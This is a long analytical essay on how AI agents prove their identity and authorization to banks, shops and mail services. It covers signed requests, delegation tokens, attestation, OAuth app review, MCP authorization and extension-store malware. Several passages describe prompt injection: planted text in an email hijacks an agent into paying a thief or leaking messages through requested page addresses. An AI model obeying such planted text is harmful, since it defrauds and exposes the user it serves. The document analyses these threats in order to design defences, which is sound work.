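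Data holders could eventually repeat Edelman's comparison for agents and see whether certified agents fail less often than uncertified ones on the same functions. But if every holder admitted only certified agents, there would be no uncertified ones to compare them with. Small, capped trials for uncertified agents would make the comparison possible and give newcomers and self-run agents a way in.

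## How an agent proves what it is

A certificate or a clean safety record helps a bank only if the bank can tell that the agent asking for access is the one that earned it. When a customer's agent asks to pay an electricity bill, the bank might want to know who provides the agent, which software is running, whether the customer authorized the payment, and whether the agent is safe. Cryptography can provide good evidence about the provider, the software and the authorization, but it can't show that the agent is safe.

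A digital signature proves that the holder of a particular secret key approved a piece of data, but an agent's safety depends on what it will do with emails and web pages that nobody has written yet. A certification body can sign a statement that an agent passed its tests, and the bank can check that the statement is genuine, but the statement is only as reliable as the tests. If planted text leads the woman's agent to pay a thief, the bank's checks could still pass, because the request comes from the right provider and the approved software, and the agent is using permission that she really gave.

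### A signed web request

Agents that identify themselves to websites have mostly used a name in the request or a published list of network addresses. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, explain that anyone can copy the name, and that a provider renting computers from a cloud company may be using addresses that someone else used before. Their draft describes Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard under which an agent signs its requests.

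The provider first generates two mathematically related large numbers, called keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. It publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on its website. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make one.

When the agent requests a page from the bank, its software writes a short text containing the bank's domain name, the address of the provider's site, the signature's start and expiry times, and a fingerprint of the public key. The software signs this text with the private key. It then sends the request with the signature, a list of what the signature covers, and the address where the bank can find the directory.

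The bank fetches the directory, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and picks out the key with the matching fingerprint. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and uses the key to check the signature. If someone has changed any of the signed details, or signed with a different key, the check fails. If the bank can't reach the directory and has no saved copy, it should treat the request as unverified rather than forged.

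The bank also has to remember which directory each key came from. Suppose an attacker publishes a key in his own directory and the bank saves it. If the bank later searched its saved keys by fingerprint alone, the attacker could sign with that key while giving Meta's address, and the bank would mistake his agent for Meta's. Meta couldn't notice, because the bank would never contact Meta's directory.

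A valid signature proves that the signer holds a key from that directory. If the directory is on Meta's domain, the bank can reasonably conclude that Meta vouches for the key. If the domain is unfamiliar, the bank learns only that it is dealing with the same party as last time. The bank can then start a safety record, but a provider with a bad record can switch to a new domain and start again. The bank should therefore give an agent from an unfamiliar domain the same tight limits as any other newcomer.

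The signature may also cover less than the bank assumes. Under the draft, an agent may sign the bank's domain name without signing the page it wants or the contents of its request. Anyone who obtains that signature can attach it to a different request to the same bank until it expires, and Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of up to 24 hours. The thief would still need a way into the woman's account, but the bank would blame the wrong agent. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* gives an example for shops in which the signature covers the page, lasts one hour and includes a nonce, a value that the agent uses only once. For a payment, a bank should also require the agent to sign the contents of the request, including the amount and the recipient.

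### What the user authorized

Web Bot Auth identifies an agent but not its user, and Meunier and Major leave delegation to a separate standard. In their example, an agent for a user named Alice works through a browser on another company's servers. The agent and the browser each sign the request to a website. The website can tell that the browser passed on a request with the agent's signature, but not that the agent had authorized the browser to act for it.

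*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes credentials that name both the user and the agent. An identity provider, such as the company behind the user's email account, issues a token that identifies the user. The agent has its own token, which can describe its provider, abilities and limits. The user then authorizes a delegation token that refers to both tokens and states what the agent may do and for how long. When the agent asks a bank to make a payment, the bank checks the signatures, confirms that the tokens belong together, and checks that the payment is within the limits set by the delegation token. An ordinary OAuth token already connects a customer with a registered app, but these credentials would add information about the agent and a clearer record of who authorized it.

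*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could look up whether it has a safety certificate and whom to contact if it malfunctions. A bank could then report or block one hijacked session without affecting the provider's other customers. The bank would still need to trust whoever entered the information, because an ID doesn't guarantee that it is true.

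Other designs focus on the particular purchase. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which signed "mandates" record what a user wanted. The version Google released in April 2026 also covers payments made when the user isn't present. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes a developer toolkit with a stricter procedure, in which a company proposes an action, the user approves that exact version, and the agent confirms it. If the recipient of the electricity payment changed after the woman approved it, she would have to approve the payment again.

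Records like these could help settle who bears a loss. If the woman approved $84 to the electricity company and the agent sent $840 elsewhere, a signed approval would be strong evidence in her favor. A general mandate to "pay my bills" would help much less. Even an exact approval wouldn't prove the bill was real, because a thief could have sent it.

### Which software is running

A provider can sign a statement that its agent runs a certain version of its software, but the bank would have to take the provider's word for it. Remote attestation provides evidence from hardware instead. A chip or a protected part of the processor computes a hash of the software as it loads. A hash is a number calculated from the whole program, and changing even one character of the program almost certainly changes the hash.

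The bank sends the server a random number. The hardware signs that number together with the hash, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The bank then checks the manufacturer's certificate and makes sure the random number is the one it sent, so that nobody can reuse an old answer. Finally, it compares the hash with those of the versions it has approved.

Apple uses this kind of method in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its devices. It records the hashes of its server software in a public log, and a device won't send data to a server whose software isn't in the log. An agent provider could offer banks something similar, so that a bank would find out immediately if the provider replaced the version the bank had tested.

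The hash must also cover everything that affects the agent's behavior. Many agents send their requests to an AI model on another company's servers. A hash of the agent's own code wouldn't change if that company switched models, as Anthropic does when a filter diverts a request from Fable 5.1 to an older model. Planted text is a harder problem because it can hijack an agent without changing its program or its hash.

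Attestation also depends on the hardware keeping its key secret. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail that extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine. An attacker is unlikely to get that in a guarded data center, but someone who wants to deceive a bank about the software on her own computer already has it.

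### What is in use in late 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, has taken up Web Bot Auth but not finished it. The September 2026 working draft expires in March 2027. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, already uses the method.

Cloudflare keeps a directory of bots and agents that it has checked. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explained how providers could apply for a separate list of signed agents, but the company merged that list with its main one on July 1, 2026. The rules in Cloudflare's *Verified bots* require an agent to identify itself honestly, through a signature or an older method such as published network addresses. The agent must also obey robots.txt, keep its request rate reasonable and not evade website owners' preferences.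 These rules mostly concern how an agent treats websites. Cloudflare can remove a service that has unpatched vulnerabilities, but a bank can't tell from a directory listing how well an agent resists planted text.

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 and had signed up 12 partners, including Adyen, Shopify and Stripe, according to Forkast. The protocol uses similar signatures, but Visa first decides which agents may have a key. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that agents are vetted for trust and reliability. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells shops how to check the signature of a "Visa-approved" agent. The agent can also send signed information that helps the shop recognize the customer and take payment. Mastercard introduced a comparable system, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026, and the payment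 company Ant International followed in April.

Meta and Sierra, which makes AI customer service agents, announced the Personal Agent Protocol on October 6, 2026. Shopify, Stripe and Walmart were among the other companies involved. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) points out that Stripe and Shopify had also joined Visa's protocol, so companies are not yet settling on one system. *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms* (Lane, 2026) reports that the Personal Agent Protocol went through four drafts in a month and reached version 1.0 in mid-November.

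Under this protocol, a company publishes a file that lists what agents may do on its site. An airline could let any agent search for flights, show bookings only to an agent whose user has signed in, and require the user's approval for a purchase. The user normally signs in on the company's own page and chooses what to allow. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) relays Sierra's announcement that every Shopify store publishes the file automatically and that Meta's agent Muse checks for it on every site it visits. Only a few weeks earlier, in September, Amazon had no name it could use to address Muse in its robots.txt file.

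The protocol is less settled than those announcements suggest. On November 17, PyTorchKR checked the files of three Shopify stores and the banking service Mercury. All four used version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0. Signed approvals, and payments tied to them, were planned but not yet available. Until they are, a company that relies on the agent to report its user's approval may have no independent proof that the user gave it.

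Mercury's use of the protocol is still important for the dispute over payments because it shows that a bank can offer agents something between reading balances and making unrestricted payments. Its customers' agents can check balances and request transfers, which Mercury sends only after they pass the account's approval rules. JPMorgan and the other large firms that barred outside agents from moving money in October allow less. Mercury's example is only a few weeks old, so it doesn't show that its approach is equally safe.

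Such a standard does not require a company to treat agents equally. According to its website, the Personal Agent Protocol gives companies control over "which personal agents to allow". A bank could use the protocol to admit every agent that meets the bank's conditions, or only its own and a partner's.

Public standards for the user's side of the transaction are less developed. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposing a project to show how organizations could apply existing identity standards to agents. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, has set up working groups on agent payments.

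### Agents that do not identify themselves

An agent that wants to pass for a person can leave out the signature. Meunier and Major say that their protocol is for honest clients, and that a site can infer nothing about a visitor from a missing signature. People's browsers don't send these signatures either. Web Bot Auth therefore helps a bank admit agents it trusts, but not detect agents that pose as people. To detect those by cryptography, the bank would have to demand proof from its human customers too.

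Google engineers proposed a system of that kind, called Web Environment Integrity, in 2023. A website could request proof that a visitor's browser was running on a genuine, unmodified device. The browser would contact an attester, such as the operating system's maker, which would examine the device and sign a token containing its verdict. The website would check the signature and decide how to treat the visitor. The engineers hoped this would help sites detect bots, fake ad views and cheating in games.

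Mozilla and the makers of the Brave and Vivaldi browsers objected. Critics feared that websites would serve only browsers and operating systems approved by a few large companies. Someone with an unusual browser or a modified phone could lose access to her bank despite doing nothing wrong. Critics also expected websites to use the system against ad blockers.

The engineers had suggested a partial remedy called a holdback, in which the browser would withhold the token on a small, random share of visits. If the share were 5 percent, a shop that turned away everyone without a token would lose one in twenty visits from ordinary customers, so it would have a strong reason to admit visitors without one. But a holdback would make the token much less useful for keeping bots out. Google abandoned the proposal in November 2023 and said it would work on a narrower check for media embedded in Android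 apps.

The critics' fears were reasonable. Android apps can already use a similar check, Google's Play Integrity. Some banking apps won't run on GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, because Google hasn't certified it. Web Bot Auth is less intrusive, since it requires nothing of human visitors and lets anyone create a key. But it could have a similar effect if websites began to treat every unsigned visitor as a hostile bot. Meunier and Major write that their draft gives websites no grounds to do that, but they can't stop websites from doing so.

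### Who keeps the list

Even if anyone can create a key, someone has to decide which keys to trust. Most shops won't investigate thousands of agents, so they will probably accept a list from a company such as Cloudflare or Visa. If that company leaves an agent off its list, the agent may lose access to a large part of the web at once, even though no individual shop has decided to refuse it.

Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts that signing requests solves a real problem but objects that Cloudflare's design makes the company both the arbiter and the gateway. He thinks this is good for Cloudflare's business and bad for an open web. Cloudflare also sells bot protection and runs a browser service that agents can use, so it has customers on both sides of the decision.

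Cloudflare has proposed registries that anyone can write. Each is a list of addresses where agents publish their keys, and a website could import one from a university, a trade group or a competitor of Cloudflare. The website would fetch each key from the agent's own address, so whoever wrote the registry couldn't secretly substitute a different key. Cloudflare's customers can also set their own rules for AI bots.

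This is a good answer to the fear that the technology requires a single gatekeeper, but one could still emerge in practice. People can write their own lists of trusted certificate authorities too, yet nearly everyone uses the list that comes with their browser. The browser makers' power is tolerable partly because they publish much of the evidence before they remove an authority. A company whose list determines which agents can shop or bank should likewise publish its criteria, give reasons for a removal and let the provider respond.

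Pattison and colleagues want agents to declare their identity, their purpose and the person they act for. In return, they would require data holders to disclose how they treat agents, since platforms often block or slow agents in secret. This seems fair, because a provider has little reason to make its agent easy to recognize if a shop can then secretly give it worse service.

### Agents without a company

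People who run their own agents can use Web Bot Auth without anyone's permission. A student with a cheap domain name can publish a key and sign her agent's requests. She is less likely to get through Visa's vetting, and a shop that relies on a list of approved agents may never check her signature.

The developers of an open-source agent can't give it a way to prove what it is by including one private key in the program. Everyone who downloaded the program could copy the key, and a thief could use it as easily as an honest user. Each user therefore needs her own key. But her key doesn't prove what software she is running, because she can change the program and keep signing with the same key.

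A bank can recognize the student's agent without an outside list, however, because it already knows her as a customer. She could sign in, confirm with a code from her phone, and register her agent's public key with her account. The bank would then accept that key only for her account, within the scopes and payment limits she chose and the bank allowed. If the agent misbehaved, the bank could cancel the key without affecting anyone else.

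This weakens the argument that a bank must refuse self-run agents because it can't tell whose they are. It wouldn't show that the agent is safe, so the bank would still have reason to keep the limits low. The argument for refusal is stronger at a shop where the student has no account, though an agent that only compares prices there can't do much harm.

### Proof without a name

If every agent has to identify itself, people may lose the ability to use the web anonymously. That matters a great deal to someone whose agent is reading about an illness or looking for a lawyer, but little at a bank, which must know its customers anyway.

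Web Bot Auth identifies the agent, which reveals little about any one user if the agent has a million of them. But if a person runs her own agent, its key identifies her on every site it visits. Meunier and Major warn against tying a key to a particular person for this reason, and they describe their protocol as the wrong choice for an agent that doesn't want to identify itself. Per-customer keys could create the same problem. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* reports that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, used one key for all its customers at the time, and that Amazon planned to give each customer a separate key. Cloudflare notes that this method doesn't identify individual users, but it would if a customer had only one user.

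One remedy is to give each company a different ID for the same user. The toolkit that Charles describes does this, so a shop and an airline can't match their records by comparing IDs. They could still match them by her email or home address if she gave it to both. The agent provider can also connect everything she does through the agent, so she has to rely on its discretion.

A blind signature goes further, because it lets someone prove that she has authorization without revealing who she is, even if the issuer and the website work together. Suppose the woman's card company will vouch that she may let an agent spend up to $50. Her agent picks a random number m as a token for the company to sign. In a simplified version, the company's public key consists of the numbers N and e, and its private key is d. To hide m, the agent picks another random number r and sends the company m × rᵉ, keeping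 only the remainder after division by N. The company raises this to the power d, which gives mᵈ × r. The agent divides by r to get mᵈ, which is a valid signature on m even though the company has never seen m.

For example, let N be 33, e be 3 and d be 7, and suppose the agent picks a token of 5 and an r of 2. The agent computes 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33 and sends the company the remainder, 7. The company computes 7⁷, divides by 33 and sends back the remainder, 28, which the agent divides by 2 to get 14. The shop checks that 14³ divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 5, which matches the token. The company has seen only 7 and 28, and the shop has seen only 5 and 14. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody can forge the signature or connect the two pairs.

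Because the company can't see what it is signing, it needs a separate key for each kind of permission, such as one that means "up to $50". The shop must also confirm that nobody has used the token before. In 2022, Apple introduced Private Access Tokens, a system based on blind signatures that lets a device show a website that it is genuine without revealing which device it is.

Anonymous tokens make it harder to punish abuse, since the shop can't report a misbehaving user by name. The issuer can reduce the damage by giving each customer only a few tokens a day. There are still gatekeepers, because each website decides whose signatures to accept and Apple decides which devices can get its tokens. A purchase that needs a delivery address isn't anonymous, however the agent proves its authority. Tokens are most useful for reading and searching, where a website has the least need to know who the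 user is.

### Stolen and borrowed keys

A thief who copies a provider's private key can sign requests that look exactly like the provider's own. Web Bot Auth has no way to signal that a key has been revoked. The provider can remove the key from its directory, but a bank that saved a copy of the directory will keep accepting the key until that copy expires, which takes up to a day in the draft's example. A provider whose agents move money could set the limit at five minutes instead. Each bank would then fetch the directory at most 288 times a day, a trivial load.

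Banks can also make stolen credentials less useful. In the toolkit that Charles describes, the agent must show with every request that it holds the key connected to its access token, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Keeping the key inside a chip makes it harder to copy. But a thief who controls the agent's computer can have the chip sign his requests without copying the key.

Lending is harder to prevent because many agent services work that way. When a company signs requests for thousands of customers, each customer in effect borrows its reputation. Cloudflare labels such services "intermediary" and warns that a website may trust the operator without trusting everyone who uses it. If one customer attacks a shop, the shop can block the whole service and lose the honest customers, or keep accepting the service and put up with the attacker. Separate keys for each customer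 would let the shop block only the attacker, but customers would lose some privacy. Cloudflare is experimenting with another approach, in which the service forwards information about the end user along with the request.

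## What OAuth and browser extension stores teach

A bank that knows which agent is calling still has to decide what to let it do. Web companies have faced similar decisions for more than a decade. Mail services and banks use OAuth, a standard way to give outside software limited access to an account, and as holders of the data they decide which software gets in. Browser makers run stores for extensions, small programs that add functions to a browser. They decide which extensions to allow, even though the extensions then work on other companies' websites.

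### From registration to revocation

In OAuth, before the woman does anything, the provider of her bill-paying agent registers with her mail service, giving the agent's name and the web address to which the service should return users. The service assigns the agent a client ID, which the agent includes whenever it asks a user for access.

When she connects the agent, it generates a secret and opens the mail service's own page in her browser. The request contains the client ID, the scopes the agent wants and a hash of the secret. Once she has signed in and agreed, the service sends her browser back to the registered address with a short-lived code. The agent sends the code and the secret to the service, which checks the secret against the hash before issuing an access token. A thief who intercepted only the code therefore can't get a token.

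Access tokens usually expire quickly. The service may also issue a refresh token, which lets the agent get new access tokens while the woman is asleep. She can revoke the agent's access on the service's settings page at any time. The service can also cancel the client ID, which cuts off the agent's access for everyone who uses it.

A scope limits what an app may do with an account, while registration, and any review that comes with it, determines which apps may ask for access. If the mail service won't register the agent, the woman never sees a consent page, even though she would have agreed. Much of the argument about selective access is therefore about registration. Google's rules for Gmail are a good example, because Google has for years reviewed apps that read mail and has published its rules and its reasons.

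### Google's review of apps that read Gmail

In July 2018 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that people at some app companies, not only their computers, were reading users' Gmail (Price 2018, *How to Stop Third-Party Companies From Reading Your Gmail*). Google replied that it already checked developers, read their privacy policies and tested their apps (MacSurfer, *Who's reading your Gmail?*). That October, Google announced much stricter rules.

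Wen (2018) gave Google's reasons in *Elevating user trust in our API ecosystem*. Developers should use mail only in ways users expect. For example, an app could collect a user's expenses from her mail for her own benefit, but not to sell market research. Apps should also meet minimum security standards to reduce the risk of a breach.

Under the current rules, review depends on the scopes an app requests. Google classifies a Gmail scope as restricted if it lets an app read, create or change messages, or control forwarding and mailbox settings. An app that requests a restricted scope must have an approved purpose, such as backing up mail, summarizing it with AI or tracking packages. The developer may not sell the data, use it for advertising or train general AI models on it. Google also bars apps for one-time or manual export of mail, even if the developer has excellent security, and doesn't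 explain why in the policy.

Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires the developer to explain why narrower scopes wouldn't be enough and submit a video showing how the app requests and uses access. If the app can access restricted data from or through a server, an outside assessor approved by Google must also examine its security at least every 12 months. Someone who writes an app for herself or a few people she knows needs no review but must click through a warning that Google hasn't verified it. Organizations can approve apps for their own staff.

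The outside examination is the Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA), maintained by the App Defense Alliance, an industry group that Google founded. It has two levels with the same requirements. At the lower level, the developer tests the app and a laboratory reviews the evidence, while at the higher level the laboratory does the testing. The App Defense Alliance's *Assurance Levels* says that the company using the framework, here Google, picks the level, and recommends basing the choice on the sensitivity of the data, the number of users and other signs of risk.

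TAC Security's *Google CASA Partner* lists the cheapest lower-level assessment at $675 and a higher-level one at $5,400. Khalil (2025), in *Google CASA 2026*, gives the same range for laboratories' published prices in November 2026. Leviathan Security's *ADA Assessments from the Team That Built the Standard* dismisses the lower level as insufficient and offers only the higher one. Leviathan has a commercial reason to say so, but a laboratory that reads a developer's own test results does depend on the developer's diligence.

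### What the review cost small developers

The first assessments were far more expensive. Wen put the fee at $15,000 to $75,000 or more, and developers owed it even if the app failed. The Register's *Google's stunning plan to avoid apps slurping Gmail inboxes* (2019) quotes James Ivings, whose small company made a tool for unsubscribing from newsletters, on facing "the likelihood of shutting down". He said Google had offered him only two auditing firms to choose from. Kyryl Bystriakov, the founder of Clean Email, welcomed stricter privacy rules but thought the requirement was overkill for companies that charge their users and don't sell data. Google answered that the same terms applied to all developers.

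Equal terms can still favor large companies, because they can spread a fixed fee over more users. An annual fee of $15,000 comes to $15 per user for an app with 1,000 users and 1.5 cents per user for an app with a million. If the fee were $675, the smaller app would pay about 68 cents per user.

Some services gave up functions rather than meet the new rules. IFTTT, a simple forerunner of today's agents, lets people connect apps so that an event in one causes an action in another. In March 2019, it removed its command for creating Gmail drafts and its Gmail triggers, which had let a new email start a task. It kept its commands for sending mail, but said that keeping the other functions would have required a massive redesign.

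Enforcement was uneven at first. In GMass' *Live Updates on the Google OAuth verification process and security audit*, a developer wrote in January 2020 that one of his apps still had full Gmail access even though it had not been assessed.

Google later replaced the original assessment with a standard set of requirements that, according to its *Security Assessment*, allows more automated testing. Even the higher level now costs about a third of the original minimum, which suggests much of the early burden came from how Google organized the review, not from the security it sought. The $675 option isn't a fair comparison because the developer does the testing.

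The trend hasn't always favored small developers. In 2024 Google withdrew an option that let some of them scan their apps themselves, according to a notice reproduced in *Casa verification* (D'Mello, 2024). In *CASA Assessment* (Temple, 2026), a developer expects to pay at least $675 per app and considers passing the cost on to users. Another developer replies that apps can often avoid the assessment by using a scope that isn't restricted. The rules thus have the useful side effect of saving money for developers who ask for less access.

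### Where scopes fall short for agents

The assessment has made apps more secure, though mostly against older kinds of attack. Wen (2019), in *Investing in the security of our API ecosystem*, reports that developers found and addressed flaws that let attackers run scripts in a user's browser or let users see more than they should. Khalil lists the six areas that CASA covers today, including authentication, access control and encryption, but an agent could do well in all six and still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

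Google's policy requires developers to protect their apps against prompt injection, with Google's own filter or another one, but a developer can meet this requirement with a filter that works badly. In May 2026, the App Defense Alliance was still developing a security assessment for AI applications, according to the Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* (2026).

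Approving apps by purpose also suits agents poorly. A package tracker does one thing, so Google can judge in advance whether it needs to read mail. An agent's provider can't list the agent's tasks, because users invent them. The woman may ask her agent to find a bill one day and a flight that fits around a doctor's appointment the next. Her provider has a reason to request every scope the agent might need, but Google's policy forbids this. It is also unclear whether finding a bill and passing the amount to a bank counts as improving her experience of email, which Google requires of reporting services.

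Google has also limited where data can go next. Microsoft explains that people who connect a personal Gmail account to its automation tool can combine it only with services Google has approved. A similar rule for agents might let the woman's agent read her bill but not send the details to her bank.

Scopes also allow bad uses of a permission along with good ones, so a hijacked agent can forward private messages with a valid token. The danger often comes from a combination of permissions. Reading mail is fairly safe if the agent can't communicate with anyone else, and opening web pages is fairly safe if it has no access to private information. An agent that can do both could leak a user's messages by putting them in the address of a page it requests. The mail service would see only that the agent read the messages, and the page's owner would see only the request.

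Google now runs an MCP server that lets agents use a Gmail mailbox. Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* lists tools for searching, reading and labeling mail and for creating drafts, but none for sending it. If planted text takes over the woman's agent, the agent can use these tools to draft an email to the thief, but she would have to send it herself. The tools limit the agent better than the scope does, because creating drafts requires the gmail.compose scope, which also allows sending in Gmail's ordinary programming interface.

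The same page advises users not to let their AI application process emails from unverified sources, because hidden instructions could hijack the session. This advice is sensible but hard to follow when the agent has to search the user's mail for a bill.

Google offers a "personal mode" in which people can connect agents they run themselves to their own accounts without app verification. This lets them take a risk with their own mailboxes that Google doesn't let a company take with thousands of mailboxes. A mailbox also contains other people's messages, but an agent connected to one account exposes far fewer people than a popular service would.

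### Finer permissions

A narrower permission can prevent some misuse. Google Drive has a scope that gives an app only the files its user picks, and 9to5Google (2019) reports that Google told apps that couldn't use this scope, such as backup apps, to prepare for restricted scope review. Google's *Update on Project Strobe* says that after changes to Android permissions, the number of apps with access to text messages and call logs fell by more than 98 percent, and that apps that lost access could still provide their core services. This is Google's own account, and some developers would surely disagree about which services were core, but it suggests that many apps had held permissions they could do without.

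For payments, an addition to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests lets an app ask for one detailed permission instead of a general scope. The woman's agent could request a payment of $84 to her electricity company, and her bank would show her exactly those details. The resulting token would not work for paying anyone else.

Read access is harder to divide up. The agent may have to search the mailbox to find the message that contains the bill. The mail service could offer access by sender or by date, but the woman would have to know in advance which senders matter. If the agent asks her permission to read each message, she may decide it would be faster to find the bill herself.

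### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) addresses part of this problem by letting an agent start with few permissions and ask for more. The agent first contacts a server without a token. The server rejects the request and identifies where to get a token and, ideally, which scopes the agent needs. If the agent later attempts something its token doesn't cover, the server should name the missing scope, and the agent can ask the user to grant it. Agentic AI Foundation explains that ordinary OAuth often assumes short interactions, while an agent may work on a task for a long time and need more permissions as it learns more.

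When an agent asks for permissions in stages, its access tends to grow. Under the rules, an agent requesting another scope should also request its earlier scopes again so that it doesn't lose them. An agent that got permission to make one payment in March may still have that permission in June, when it only needs to read a balance. A hijacked agent can also ask for more access, and a user in the middle of a task may well agree. A bank could reduce both risks by making payment permissions expire after a single use.

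The rules also prevent one server from using a token at another. An agent must name the server for which it wants a token, and each server must reject tokens meant for any other. If the woman connects her agent to a dishonest shop, the shop can't use the token it receives to read her bank balance. Authorization is optional in MCP, however, so a company can leave these protections out.

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) describes how an agent can identify itself to a company it has no prior relationship with. The agent's client ID is a web address, where its provider posts a short file listing the agent's name and the addresses users may be sent back to. The company's server reads the file, checks that the ID matches the address, and shows the user a consent page. It may also check the address against its own list of trusted domains. The document describes this freedom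 to choose trust criteria as a benefit of the design. A bank can therefore follow the rules and still admit only its partners, as it can under the Personal Agent Protocol.

An older method, which MCP now discourages, lets unknown software register itself automatically. According to AuthZed, the security company Obsidian tested 660 authorization servers and found that only 4 percent supported it. Most companies evidently didn't want to give a client ID to every program that requested one, or saw no reason to.

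Under the newer method, a malicious program can still impersonate an agent that runs on a user's own computer. Such an agent receives the code at an address on that computer, so a malicious program there can claim a famous agent's client ID and receive the code instead. The woman would see a name she trusts on the consent page, and signed requests wouldn't fully prevent the impersonation.

### How an extension store works

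A browser extension can do much of what a browser agent does. With the right permissions, it can read any page its user opens, change what she sees and press buttons for her. Its developer lists the permissions in a file called a manifest and uploads the extension to a store such as the Chrome Web Store, where Google's staff and software review it. Chrome warns the user about the broadest permissions before she installs it.

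The Chrome Web Store signs each version of an extension, and Chrome checks the signature so that nobody can alter the extension on its way to the user. Chrome installs updates automatically, but if an update requires a permission with a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees. If Google decides that an extension is malware, it can remove it from the store and disable it in browsers that already have it. Few data holders have that kind of power over an agent, since a bank, for example, can only block the agent from the bank's own systems.

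### Harmful extensions in the Chrome Web Store

Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, studied how well this system worked between July 2020 and May 2023. Google keeps no public archive of deleted extensions, so they used ChromeStats, a service that copied the store's contents every day. They found 10,426 extensions that Google had removed for containing malware and 15,404 for breaking other rules. Their study also included 184 extensions with known security flaws.

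The extensions with malware had 280 million users in total, and all three groups together had 346 million. Someone who installed two of the extensions counts twice, so the number of people is smaller. But the totals leave out any malware that Google had not found by the time of the study.

Harmful extensions also stayed in the store for a long time. Those with malware remained for an average of 380 days after their last update, and one called TeleApp remained for eight and a half years. Hsu and colleagues consider 380 days a lower bound on how long the malware was available, because an extension may have been harmful before that update. But the true average could be lower, since many older extensions could download new code without an update and might have turned harmful later.

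Google replied that less than 1 percent of extensions contain malware, according to Techzine's *‘Substantial risk of malicious extensions in Chrome Web Store’*. The share was about 4 percent in the data that Hsu and colleagues collected. Both figures can be right, because Google was describing the store at one moment, while the study counted everything that had passed through it in almost three years. AdGuard's *Google is failing miserably at weeding out bad extensions, new research indicates* takes the study as proof that Google hardly controls its store. AdGuard makes an ad blocker and has its own disputes with Google, but it is hard to defend leaving extensions with malware in the store for an average of 380 days.

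User ratings and permissions did little to identify harmful extensions. Users rated extensions with malware almost as highly as harmless ones, with a median of nearly five stars out of five for both. Harmful extensions asked for more permissions but used much the same browser functions. They also tended not to request access to all websites at once. Hsu and colleagues suspect that their developers wanted to avoid the closer review that such a request brings. Instead, a quarter of the extensions with malware listed at least 198 separate addresses. Similarly, a bank that reviews only agents requesting payments above $500 should expect some to request slightly less to avoid review.

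Google also seems to have missed extensions that were easy to catch. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot tools that contained the same script. Google removed three of them for breaking its rules, one each in January, February and March 2023, although none had changed in that time. Moreno and Vallina-Rodriguez (2024) found in *Did I Vet You Before?* that 86 percent of infringing extensions closely resembled ones that the store had already vetted. Google's review was slow, but it caught much that outside tools missed. In the same study, antivirus programs detected only 1 percent of the malware that Google had flagged.

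### Approved extensions that turned harmful

Review before publication gives little protection if the developer changes the extension afterward. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension with more than six million Chrome users and Google's "Featured" badge, had been copying users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. The copying began with an update in July, which Chrome delivered automatically to people who had installed the extension for a different purpose.

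An honest developer can also lose control of an extension. In December 2024 attackers sent extension developers emails that looked like warnings from Google. The emails linked to a genuine Google consent page, where the attackers' app asked for permission to manage the developer's extensions. An employee of the security company Cyberhaven granted it. The attackers then uploaded an altered version of the company's extension, which passed Google's review. *A Study on Malicious Browser Extensions in 2025* (2025) cites a BleepingComputer report that hackers hijacked 35 Chrome extensions in this campaign.

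OAuth worked as designed in the Cyberhaven case. The employee signed in on Google's page, the app used only the scope it had requested, and the thieves never needed a password. The store's signature was also valid, so users' browsers accepted the altered extension. A bank could face the same problem with an agent that has a clean record and a correct key if an employee at the agent's provider is careless.

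### The dispute over Manifest V3

Google's main response to harmful extensions was Manifest V3, a new version of the manifest that it released in November 2020. It requires developers to put all of an extension's code in the package they submit. Under the previous version, an extension could pass review and then download different code from its developer's server. The security case for this requirement is strong, because reviewers can't check code that isn't in the package.

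Most of the anger was about another change, which affected how extensions block ads. Ad blockers had used a function that let them inspect each request a page made and allow, change or block it before Chrome proceeded. Under Manifest V3, an ordinary extension gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. Google argued that an extension could then block ads without seeing everything its user does online, and that pages would load faster. It said in 2019 that 42 percent of malicious extensions used the old function, but that figure proves little unless we also know how many harmless extensions used it.

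The makers of ad blockers replied to Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, that a fixed list can't deal with every advertiser's trick. Chrome limits the number of rules, and some decisions depend on details that a rule can't express. Updating the rules packaged with an extension can require a new submission to the store, while advertisers can change their methods within hours. Raymond Hill, who develops uBlock Origin, released a less capable version called uBlock Origin Lite for the new system. Critics such as EFF also pointed out that Manifest V3 still lets extensions watch a user's requests if they have permission, so a spying extension could go on spying even though ad blockers had lost their best tool.

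Google delayed the change several times and made concessions, including higher limits on the number of rules. Businesses could keep the old blocking function for extensions they installed on their employees' computers. In 2025 Chrome disabled the remaining extensions that used the older manifest, including the original uBlock Origin.

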